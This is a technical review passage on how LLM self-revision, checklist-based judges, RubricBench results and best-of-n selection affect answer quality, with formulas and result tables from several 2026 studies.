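Every revision can repair wrong items and break right ones. Let *a* be the share of items that are right before the revision, *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong item, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. The share that is right afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)r$$

The first term counts the right items that survive and the second the wrong items that the revision repairs. Subtracting *a* from both sides shows that the answer improves only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab. In words, the repaired items must outnumber the broken ones. In terms of the two rates, the condition is

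$$\frac{r}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

This condition is harder to satisfy when the draft is better. If half the items are right, the repair rate r only has to exceed the breakage rate b, but if 90 percent are right, r has to be more than nine times b. A model that repairs 20 percent of wrong items and breaks 5 percent of right ones will raise a draft with 50 percent of its items right to 57.5 percent, but lower one with 90 percent right to 87.5 percent. If the rates stay constant, repeated revision moves every draft towards r/(r + b), which is 80 percent here. This may partly explain why unguided revision so often disappoints with strong models, whose drafts start with more items right.

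Lee and colleagues tracked changes in correctness as DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, revised without feedback. At the first revision, 1.4 percent changed from wrong to right and 2.6 percent from right to wrong. These figures only make sense as percentages of checklist items, although the paper describes them as percentages of responses. The 42.7 percent that stayed right and the 2.6 percent that became wrong add up to 45.3 percent right before the revision. That is close to DeepSeek-R1's average item score of 44.8 and far from the 8.1 percent of its answers that were complete.

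The table gives all four revisions as percentages of all items. For the last two revisions, the small shares are assigned in the way that best fits the running totals.

| Revision | Stayed right | Broken | Repaired | Stayed wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 53.3 | −1.2 |
| 2nd | 25.0 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 47.8 | −11.0 |
| 3rd | 31.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 64.3 | +1.4 |
| 4th | 33.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 64.8 | +0.1 |

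Since these are shares of all items, the first revision lowered the share of correct items by 1.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 fixed about 2.6 percent of its wrong items and broke about 5.7 percent of its right ones. It would have needed to fix about 4.8 percent of its wrong items to break even.

Almost all the damage came at the second revision, when the model broke more than two-fifths of the items it had gotten right. The average length of its reasoning had dropped by 69.7 percent between the first and second turns, and phrases associated with self-correction had become much rarer. In one example from the third turn, the model reviewed its solution to a probability problem and decided that no substantive refinements were needed. Leaving an answer alone wouldn't break anything, though, so a likelier cause is that the model often replaced a full solution with a shorter text. The judge reads only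 the latest version, so it wouldn't see anything the shorter text left out.

Pass barely changed, going from 8.1 to 8.5, 8.6, 7.9 and 7.9, so the complete answers mostly stayed complete while the incomplete ones got worse. A developer who looked only at Pass would miss that decline.

With feedback, a model fixes more of the items it failed, but it still breaks some that it had passed. LLaMA-3.1-70B passed 83.4 percent of its items after one guided revision. To stay at that level, it had to repair wrong items at about five times the rate at which it broke right ones. It didn't, and after the second revision it passed 81.7 percent. Pass rose from 43.2 to 59.2 in the same step, presumably because some answers became complete while others lost several items. The guided prompt lists only the failures, so the model gets no reminder of what to preserve, as happened with the length limit in the water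 notice. Sending the whole checklist with the failed items marked might reduce this problem, though it would make the prompt longer.

A model can also limit the harm from unguided revision by stopping. On average, the models stopped around the third or fourth turn, and those that continued longer tended to have lower final scores. The extra revisions may not have caused the lower scores, because the weaker open-weight reasoning models were also the ones that stopped later. Extra thinking within each turn helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a little more, but its improvement from turn to turn stayed small however long it reasoned.

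### Feedback on planted and real errors

The newest models in RefineBench date from 2025. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran a related experiment with a newer one. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a related wrong one, or reversing a logical condition. It also wrote the simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the damaged answers with and without that feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the revision had fixed the planted error.

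Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems fixed.

| Reviser and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26 | 53 |

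Gemini 3 Flash fixed most planted errors unaided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't find their own faults. But these faults were easier to find than those in RefineBench. Each was a small change to an otherwise strong answer, and the surrounding text would often contradict it. The model that planted the errors was also one of the two that looked for them. More importantly, the planted errors were errors by any reader's standard, whereas a RefineBench item can depend on what an examiner happened to want.

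Don-Yehiya and colleagues dealt with the same distinction when they selected real conversations. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, a preference that rereading the recipe would not reveal. They used a model to remove such cases and keep only feedback that would apply to anyone who made the same request, which left slightly less than half. RefineBench had no such filter, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results.

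The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. When people checked the judge's verdicts, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. The fix rates also can't show whether the improvements from revision offset any new problems, because they cover only one known problem per answer, not the revision's other changes.

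Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare whole answers, much as the AlpacaEval judge does, in cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the one without had not. For planted errors, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 80.9 percent of cases when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but in only 54.6 percent when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real conversations the figures were 54 and 34 percent, though the unreliable labels make these less trustworthy. Some of the remaining verdicts were ties. The checklist misses any problem it doesn't list, but replacing it with an overall comparison would introduce a different weakness, because that comparison often misses the specific fault that the revision fixed.

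Errors that can be repaired only with feedback also seem harder to judge. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time for errors it had repaired without feedback, and 72.2 percent for errors it had repaired only with feedback.

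## How model-written checklists compare with human ones in RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human checklists with ones that a model writes from the request alone, which RefineBench didn't test. They are a separate group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested single-call judging. They had models use a checklist to pick the better of two answers, which is best-of-n selection with n = 2.

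### How the benchmark works

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a human label for the better answer. Chat requests make up 36.5 percent of the pairs, coding and science about 24 percent each, and instruction following and safety the rest. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of these ways:

- The request combined several requirements, some of which it might leave unstated.
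- The worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- The reasoning contained at least two errors, which a correct final result could hide.

Accuracy on RubricBench is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary requests.

A team of nine experts wrote the human checklists, which have two to ten yes/no items and usually four to six. Two annotators each wrote a list from the request alone. If they had seen the answers, they could have written items that merely described the better one, which would have given the human lists an unfair advantage. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the items on which the annotators agreed.

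### Accuracy with no list, the model's own list and a human list

Each judge chose between two answers under three conditions: without a checklist, with a checklist it had first written from the request, and with the human checklist. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Human checklist | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
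| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Without a checklist, two judges scored well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which is possible because so many of the worse answers look better. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own checklists, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from theirs. Replacing the judges' checklists with human ones added another 22 to 28 points, with a median of 27.

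The gap could still come from models applying their own checklists badly. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92 percent of the time with human checklists and 61 percent with checklists written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83 and 54 percent on the same pairs. Accuracy therefore fell by about 30 points when Gemini wrote the checklist instead of a human, but by less than 10 when Gemini did the judging. The sample is small, but a 30-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

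Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B in *Support Vector Rubrics* and found a similar gap of 24.1 points. Self-written checklists showed no benefit on average across five judges, with accuracy of 57.3 percent with the judge's own checklist and 57.4 percent without one.

Even with human checklists, most judges in RubricBench were wrong about 15 percent of the time. In one such case, the request was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional quarterback, while the other used a real name but had a college setting and wasn't a screenplay. The judge marked both answers as failing the NFL item, then picked the screenplay because it met four of the five items. A program that adds up equally weighted passes would also pick the screenplay, so best-of-n selection needs larger weights for essential items even when the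 checklist is good.

### More lists, more refinement and more human items

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra computation could make up for a poor checklist. When they increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57 percent. Having the models refine their rubrics over two further steps didn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7 to 46.4 and then 45.7 percent, while Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0 to 58.6 and then 58.2 percent.

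*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* reports more mixed results from refining checklists. In its tests on pairs of answers, refined checklists worked best of six kinds for two small judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-4o, which had written all the checklists, the refined ones worked worse than any other kind and worse than no checklist.

Adding human items did help. Going from two items to eight raised Gemini-3-Flash from 75.4 to 85.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini from 64.5 to 72.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling works only when the underlying rubric is sound. But the comparison is uneven, because sampling more rubrics takes more computation, while adding human items supplies information that an expert has already worked out. Most human lists have no more than six items, so the upper end of the range is usually just the whole list. Even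 with two randomly chosen human items, Gemini-3-Flash scored about 17 points higher than with a full checklist of its own.

### Missing items and extra items

To see what was wrong with the model-written lists, Zhang and colleagues matched their items against the human ones. They define two measures:

$$\text{rubric recall}=\frac{\text{human items that the model's list matches}}{\text{all human items}}$$

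$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{model items that match no human item}}{\text{all model items}}$$

Auto-Rubric, one of the checklist-writing methods RubricBench tested, missed about three-fifths of the human items (40.4 percent recall), and about three-quarters of its own items had no human counterpart (a 76.2 percent hallucination rate).

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the second measure, because an item absent from the human list isn't necessarily wrong. The human lists cover only essential requirements, and the reviewer removed anything the annotators didn't agree on. Auto-Rubric's lists are also much longer, at 13.2 items on average. If a human list has five items and a model's list has 13 distinct ones, including all five, the other eight still count as hallucinations, a rate of 62 percent.

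The matching rule is also strict. Two items match only if essentially the same answers would satisfy both, so a model that splits one human item into three narrower ones may get no credit. A language model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79 percent of 200 sampled items.

Other measures suggest that far fewer items are useless. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each item was, with the lowest rating for items that were invented or irrelevant. It gave that rating to 17.9 percent of model-written items and 10.1 percent of human ones. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* compared items manually on a different set of requests and found no human counterpart for 54 of 158 generated items, about a third. Many of these covered points that the request didn't state but that mattered for judging the answer.

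The missing items are a bigger problem. In one RubricBench request, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human checklist has items on whether the answer points out the missing information, avoids calculating from a guess, and asks the user for the rate. The model-written checklist instead has items on the arithmetic under an assumed rate. A judge using it rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3 percent.

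This is the same failure as the invented telephone number in the water notice. It would do more damage in refinement, because the answer that sensibly asked for the rate would be marked incomplete, and the model would probably replace the question with a guess.

The problem is worst for safety requests, where judges using self-generated lists picked the better answer in only 25 to 39 percent of pairs, compared with 89 to 95 percent with human lists. The better answer is often a refusal, but a list that follows the wording of a harmful request rewards compliance.

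Showing the model examples of human rubrics may help it include some of the criteria it misses. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves rubrics written for similar requests and adds them to the prompt. On health and research questions, the resulting rubrics were closer to the human ones than rubrics generated from the request alone, which captured the general intent but missed finer criteria, such as clinical ones.

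### When a checklist helps a judge

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* tested whether a judge should use a checklist only when it is unsure. Eight judges each evaluated every case ten times without a checklist, and a judge received one only if its verdicts varied enough. The study tested six ways of writing the checklist, for 48 combinations of judge and method.

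When judges compared two answers, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations. When they rated single answers from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any. A benefit was harder to detect in the rating test because it had only 250 answers, compared with 885 pairs in the other test, and the human raters often disagreed. Still, the result counts against using a checklist by default.

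Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a checklist can make a judge much less accurate. They tested judges on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

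| Judge and test | No rubric | Rubric from the request alone | Rubric from the request and sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every setting. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, because their judge prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher. If the test counts ties as errors, a judge using a list of easy items that both answers pass would score below chance.

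These losses seem to conflict with the small gains in RubricBench, but the choice of pairs probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues picked many pairs in which a judge's first impression would be wrong, so almost any checklist that draws attention away from length and formatting could help. On ordinary pairs, the first impression is often right, and a poor checklist can override it. Sun and colleagues found this on three general benchmarks for judges, where GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent without a checklist and 78.5 percent with one it wrote itself. JudgeBench fits this explanation less well, since GPT-4o's accuracy there was already low and still fell by almost 13 points.

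### Writing the list after seeing some answers

Adding sample answers to the prompt improved the rubrics in all four of Shen and colleagues' settings, but the improved rubrics beat using no rubric in only one. A model that writes a rubric from the request alone must predict where answers will differ. Sample answers show which requirements every answer meets and which ones only some meet.

Shen and colleagues build on this with recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). If more than two of eight sample answers satisfy an item, a model breaks that item into narrower ones. For the water notice, "Is it useful to residents?" might become "Does it give the hours?" and "Does it tell residents how to prepare?" The method then removes overlapping items and any that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It weights the remaining items so that related ones don't count the same quality several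 times. With RRD, GPT-4o reached 73.3 percent on JudgeBench and 73.7 percent on PPE.

Best-of-n selection already produces the samples, so writing the checklist after them instead of before adds no model calls, although it lengthens the prompt and delays judging. This approach also goes further than DIVA's reweighting, because the checklist items themselves can change based on the candidates.

The benefit depends heavily on which models wrote the samples. The 73.3 percent on JudgeBench came from samples by both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 62.3 percent, and the gain over no rubric fell from 17.7 points to 6.7. With equal weights, accuracy was 57.4 percent, a gain of less than two points. GPT-4o also wrote the answers in these JudgeBench pairs, so the smaller gains are the better guide to ordinary best-of-n selection, where one model writes all the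 candidates. Shen and colleagues attribute the advantage of the mixed samples to their diversity. Gemini may also have solved more of the questions, so parts of its solutions could have ended up in the rubric.

Comparing samples shows how answers differ but not which differences are improvements. In the water notice, only sample 3 has a telephone number. A model comparing the four samples might add an item that rewards giving a number or one that penalises inventing it. If every answer to the savings question assumes an interest rate, the comparison may draw attention to the choice of rate without suggesting that the model should have asked for it. Shen and colleagues also warn that splitting items too far can produce criteria that track accidental features of the samples.

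Some methods avoid the first problem by starting from answers of known quality. *QUBRIC* (2026) prompts the model with a better and a worse answer and has it turn what the worse one lacks into critical items. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a rubric only if it reproduces the known preference. In best-of-n selection, however, the better answer isn't known in advance, since the checklist is used to find it.

A weaker model can roughly substitute for that knowledge. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate five rubrics and keep the one whose items best separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They then add items and remove misleading ones. To measure the rubric's quality, they rank answers from eight other models with it and with an expert rubric, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

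Across four benchmarks, the average correlation rose from 0.359 for a first draft to 0.428 after two rounds of refinement. Adding items from the four discarded drafts didn't help, which fits the RubricBench finding that sampling more rubrics adds little. The largest improvement in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388, came after a model wrote deliberately weak answers, a reviewer listed their defects, and the program turned the defects into new items. A developer could add this step to best-of-n selection, but every request would then need extra calls.

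So far, such methods haven't closed the gap on RubricBench. In Sun and colleagues' tests with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, RRD scored 57.6 percent, slightly below the 59.0 percent for self-written lists. Tkachenko and colleagues report 59.8 percent for Rubricon, though that figure excludes pairs whose rubric scores were close.

Sun and colleagues came much closer to human checklists by learning from labelled preferences, scoring 82.8 percent compared with 83.1 percent. Their method compares preferred and rejected answers to build a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. It then trains a small selector to pick six for each request and learns a weight for each criterion. The judge itself is not trained. They used training data from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets that supplied RubricBench's pairs. They removed overlapping text, but the method may still have benefited from learning similar preferences.

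The learned criteria and the human lists led to different verdicts on 26.8 percent of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. This is further evidence that a good list can differ from the human one. But when Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 percent. Most of the advantage over self-written lists therefore came from learning the weights, which a model can't do from a handful of unlabelled samples.

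## When choosing among several sampled answers helps

A RubricBench judge chooses between only two answers, while best-of-n selection can involve four, 16 or more. The benefit of best-of-n selection depends on how much the answers differ in quality and how well the judge ranks them.

### The expected gain

Consider all the answers a model might write to one request, and suppose that their quality and their judge scores are jointly normal. This means that both follow bell curves and that quality rises in a straight line with the score, apart from random noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality and ρ the correlation between quality and score. An answer whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρσz above average. Selection returns the answer with the largest z, so the expected gain over a single answer is

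$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.42 for n = 8, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.16 for n = 40.

Suppose an outside grader marks answers out of 100, the standard deviation among answers to the same request is 10 points, and the judge's correlation with the grader is 0.3. Choosing among four answers gains 0.3 × 10 × 1.03, or 3.1 points. Sixteen answers gain 5.3 points but require four times as many calls. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would gain 6.2 points with only four answers, so the judge is the limiting factor here. But if the standard deviation is only 2 points, even a perfect judge choosing among 16 answers gains just 3.5 points, and a developer should work on the samples instead.

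Results from Zhang and colleagues, who also tested single-call judging, fit the formula well. Their judges used the supplied rubrics to choose among frozen models' answers to medical and science questions. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain in rubric score was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40. The second gain is 2.2 times the first, close to the formula's 2.1.

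The formula assumes that the judge is as reliable about its top-scoring answers as about the rest. If its worst mistakes are passing bad answers, those answers will collect among the top scores, and the gain will level off sooner.

### How much the answers differ

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* examines the spread among samples from three small instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests): Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 250 prompts, and a program selected an answer by voting, without a judge. For maths, it returned the most common final answer. For text, it converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, grouped similar vectors into clusters, and returned the most central answer in the largest cluster.

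Voting raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points on 50 maths problems. On 120 open-ended prompts, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, with GPT-4o-mini as the outside grader. These figures use whichever number of samples worked best for each model, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. On 200 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.5 points, compared with about 15 on the original 50.

The gain on open-ended prompts was small because the answers were very similar. On the median open-ended prompt, 97 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell into one cluster. For the prompt "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened with the same framing and differed only in which factors they listed.

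Those differences might matter a lot in checklist scoring. An item on veterinary bills, or on where the owner would keep the horse, could separate answers that the vote treats as equivalent. Answers with the same meaning can also differ in format or in whether they include an important caveat. The study tests voting, not checklists, and its measure of diversity is only a rough substitute for σ. According to its limitations section, answers that share a template but differ in substance count as one cluster.

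Voting also returns the most typical answer, so it misses a rare answer that is much better than the rest, which a checklist could pick. The gains Zhang and colleagues found imply that ρσ was about 8 points out of 100. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the quality spread was at least that large. Their questions and sampling settings were different, but open-ended answers can vary enough on a rubric to make selection worthwhile.

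Instruction tuning seems to be one reason the clusters are so large. On the median prompt, only 38 percent of answers from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which has not had this training, fell in the largest cluster. All the answers from a larger instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell in one cluster, though the test covered only 20 prompts. The study reports eight samples per prompt for all three figures, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97 percent, so the comparison may mix sample sizes. Different sample sizes probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between 38 and 97 percent.

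The base model, however, isn't a good source of candidates. Its answers were so much worse that voting among them did not match a single answer from the instruction-tuned model. The comparison may be partly unfair to the base model, because it ran without the chat format that the other model used, and the grader may have penalised its style.

Raising the temperature also increases diversity, by making a model choose less likely words more often. Qwen2.5-3B's single answers scored 0.81 points lower at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1.0. Voting recovered only 0.17 points, leaving the result 0.64 points below a single answer at 1.0.

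A good judge might do better than a vote at the higher temperature. In the formula, a higher temperature helps if the increase in σ, multiplied by ρ and m_n, exceeds the loss in average quality. With a correlation of 0.5, σ would have to increase by about 1.6 points to offset a 0.81-point loss when choosing among four answers, but by only 0.9 when choosing among 16. Even the smaller increase is large on a ten-point scale, so raising the temperature seems to sacrifice too much quality for the useful variety it adds.

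### How well the judge ranks answers to one request

The correlation in the formula applies to answers to the same request. Developers often test a judge on answers to many requests at once, which can make it look much better at selection than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each request had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100.

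GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Differences between requests accounted for 81 percent of the variation in reference scores, because some requests drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones. A judge that recognised only which requests were easy would agree with the reference scores fairly well overall but be useless for choosing among answers to the same request. Tests such as RubricBench avoid this problem by pairing answers to the same request.

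Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the gain from perfect selection that a judge achieves. In the formula, perfect selection gains σm_n, so recovery should equal ρ. The table compares recovery with ρ for five judges on a sample of 500 requests.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within requests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
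| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays within six percentage points of the within-request correlation for every judge, even though the scores aren't normally distributed. The correlation across all answers is always higher and would make the weaker judges look about twice as useful as they were. The reference scores only approximate quality, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

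Adding bad candidates can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the correlation across all answers rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, but the judge was no better at ranking the original four. An obviously bad answer widens the spread and is easy to reject, but a capable model rarely writes one.

These candidates were more varied than those in ordinary best-of-n selection, because they came from two models and two sets of instructions. In a pilot with several samples from one model, recovery was 2.2 percent, and the judge picked the best of four answers 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random choice. The pilot had 24 requests, so it shows little except that recovery can be much lower when the samples are similar.

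The voting study also tested having a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, read all its answers to a prompt and pick the one most consistent with the others. On maths, with 16 answers to choose from, it scored 12 points lower than it would have by always returning its first answer. On open-ended prompts, it gained 0.33 points with eight answers but had no measurable gain with 64.

### From comparing two answers to picking from a set

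Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on research agents, systems that search for sources and write long reports from them. They copied agents' existing work and had a language model plant one fault in each copy, such as an unsupported citation or a fabricated finding. Two annotators checked each pair of original and faulty copy. The benchmark contains 140 pairs with faults in the agent's reasoning, 132 with faults in its use of search and other tools, and 200 with faults in the final report.

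The judge scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7 percent of the reasoning pairs, 54.5 percent of the tool-use pairs and 47.5 percent of the report pairs. Ties count as failures, so a success rate near 50 percent can still be better than chance. One judge, Qwen3-32B, succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs. It almost certainly gave both versions the same score in most pairs, since even random differences would have favoured the original about half the time.

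Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set with four to seven faulty versions. The drop was largest for the long records of an agent's steps and smaller for the final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable with this scoring rule, because the original must outscore every faulty version. If a judge succeeded on 80 percent of pairs and the results were independent, it would succeed on only 33 percent of sets with five faulty versions. The real drop should be smaller, because every comparison uses the same score for the original, so the results aren't independent. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that judging becomes less reliable with more candidates.

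Accuracy is also a harsher measure than expected gain. A selector that returns the second-best answer gets no credit for accuracy, but the user may lose very little. In the formula, adding candidates always increases the expected gain if the judge's scores correlate positively with answer quality, even though it makes the best answer harder to pick. A user who wants a better report should care more about the quality of the selected answer than whether it was the best in the set.

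Judging a smaller piece of text made the planted faults easier to detect. When the judge assessed only the affected part of a report with a rubric, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.0 to 55.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5 to 56.9. In ordinary best-of-n selection, nobody knows in advance which part contains the fault, so a program would have to judge every part. Whole samples also differ in many places, which makes their parts harder to match.

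### Ties at the top

A short yes/no checklist often leaves several answers tied for the top score, and such ties become more likely as n grows. Suppose a checklist has five equally weighted items and each answer has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each one. Two answers then tie about 32 percent of the time. With four answers, the chance that two or more share the top score is 57 percent, and with 16 it is almost 99 percent. On average, about five of the 16 answers pass every item, and the checklist provides no basis for choosing among them.

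A longer checklist reduces ties for the top score, but harder items can reduce them more. With ten items at the same 80 percent pass rate, at least two of 16 answers tie for the top score 68 percent of the time. With only five items at a 50 percent pass rate, this happens 58 percent of the time. Ties are probably more common in practice, because real items are not independent and answers from one model often pass or fail the same ones.

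Weighting checklist items differently can give different scores to answers that fail different items, as it did for the recipes. Answers that fail the same items, or pass the whole list, still get the same score, so the judge has to record more than a yes or a no to rank them.

One way to reduce ties is to grade each checklist item instead of marking it yes or no. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 0-to-10 ratings reduced ties but were not always more accurate. In all four settings, ratings from the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with stronger models' labels less often than its yes/no verdicts did. A finer scale can also still leave many ties. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 could give any number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and tied 66.5 percent of pairs.

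Landesberg found that rescaling the scores does not help either. A calibration that preserved their order raised the correlation across all answers by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

Direct comparison breaks ties more effectively than separate scoring. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, first scoring the answers separately, then reading them together and choosing one. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. When the separate scores tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison chose that answer 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods.

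The improvement did not carry over to choosing among four answers. In a stricter test that compared every pair of the four, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring with GPT-4.1-mini, and also in a small pilot with GPT-5. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four answers to 120 for 16. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons for n answers, or 15 for 16, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

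A checklist can be part of the comparison. In Sun and colleagues' pairwise prompt, the judge marks both answers pass or fail on every item and then picks the better answer on that item. If both versions of the water notice tell residents how to prepare, the judge can still prefer the one with clearer advice. A program could limit the extra computation by scoring all the answers separately and comparing only those that tie for first place.

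### Rubric scores against other selectors

Selecting with a rubric takes more work than asking for one overall score, so it is worth doing only if it gives better results. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on their report pairs. The table shows how often each judge scored the original report higher than the faulty one when given the whole report.

| Judge | One overall score | Average over rubric dimensions |
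|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% |

The rubric helped all four judges, but perhaps partly by breaking ties, since an average of several ratings can take more values than a single rating. On agents' reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 22.9 to 37.1 percent, but Qwen3-8B fell from 3.6 to 0.7 percent. The rubrics used general dimensions such as factual accuracy, not yes/no items written for one request, so these results are weak evidence about checklists.

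*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) compares a rubric-based selector in actual best-of-n selection with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. This reward model reasons in writing before it chooses between two answers. C2 adds a rubric with a short analysis and a list of questions, which a second model writes after reading the request and both answers. The judge first labels the rubric helpful or misleading and, if misleading, judges the answers again without it.

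To train C2, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics for each pair of answers and measured how each rubric shifted an untrained judge towards or away from the answer people preferred. They kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They then trained the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. The reward model was trained on the same 5,000 pairs, without rubrics.

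Both selectors then chose among answers from a frozen Qwen3-8B. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics (MATH500), logic (LogiQA), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and open-ended requests (Arena-Hard). All scores are percentages.

| Test | Reward model, n = 4 | Reward model, n = 16 | C2, n = 4 | C2, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
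| MATH500 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| LogiQA | 73.0 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| IFEval | 85.0 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
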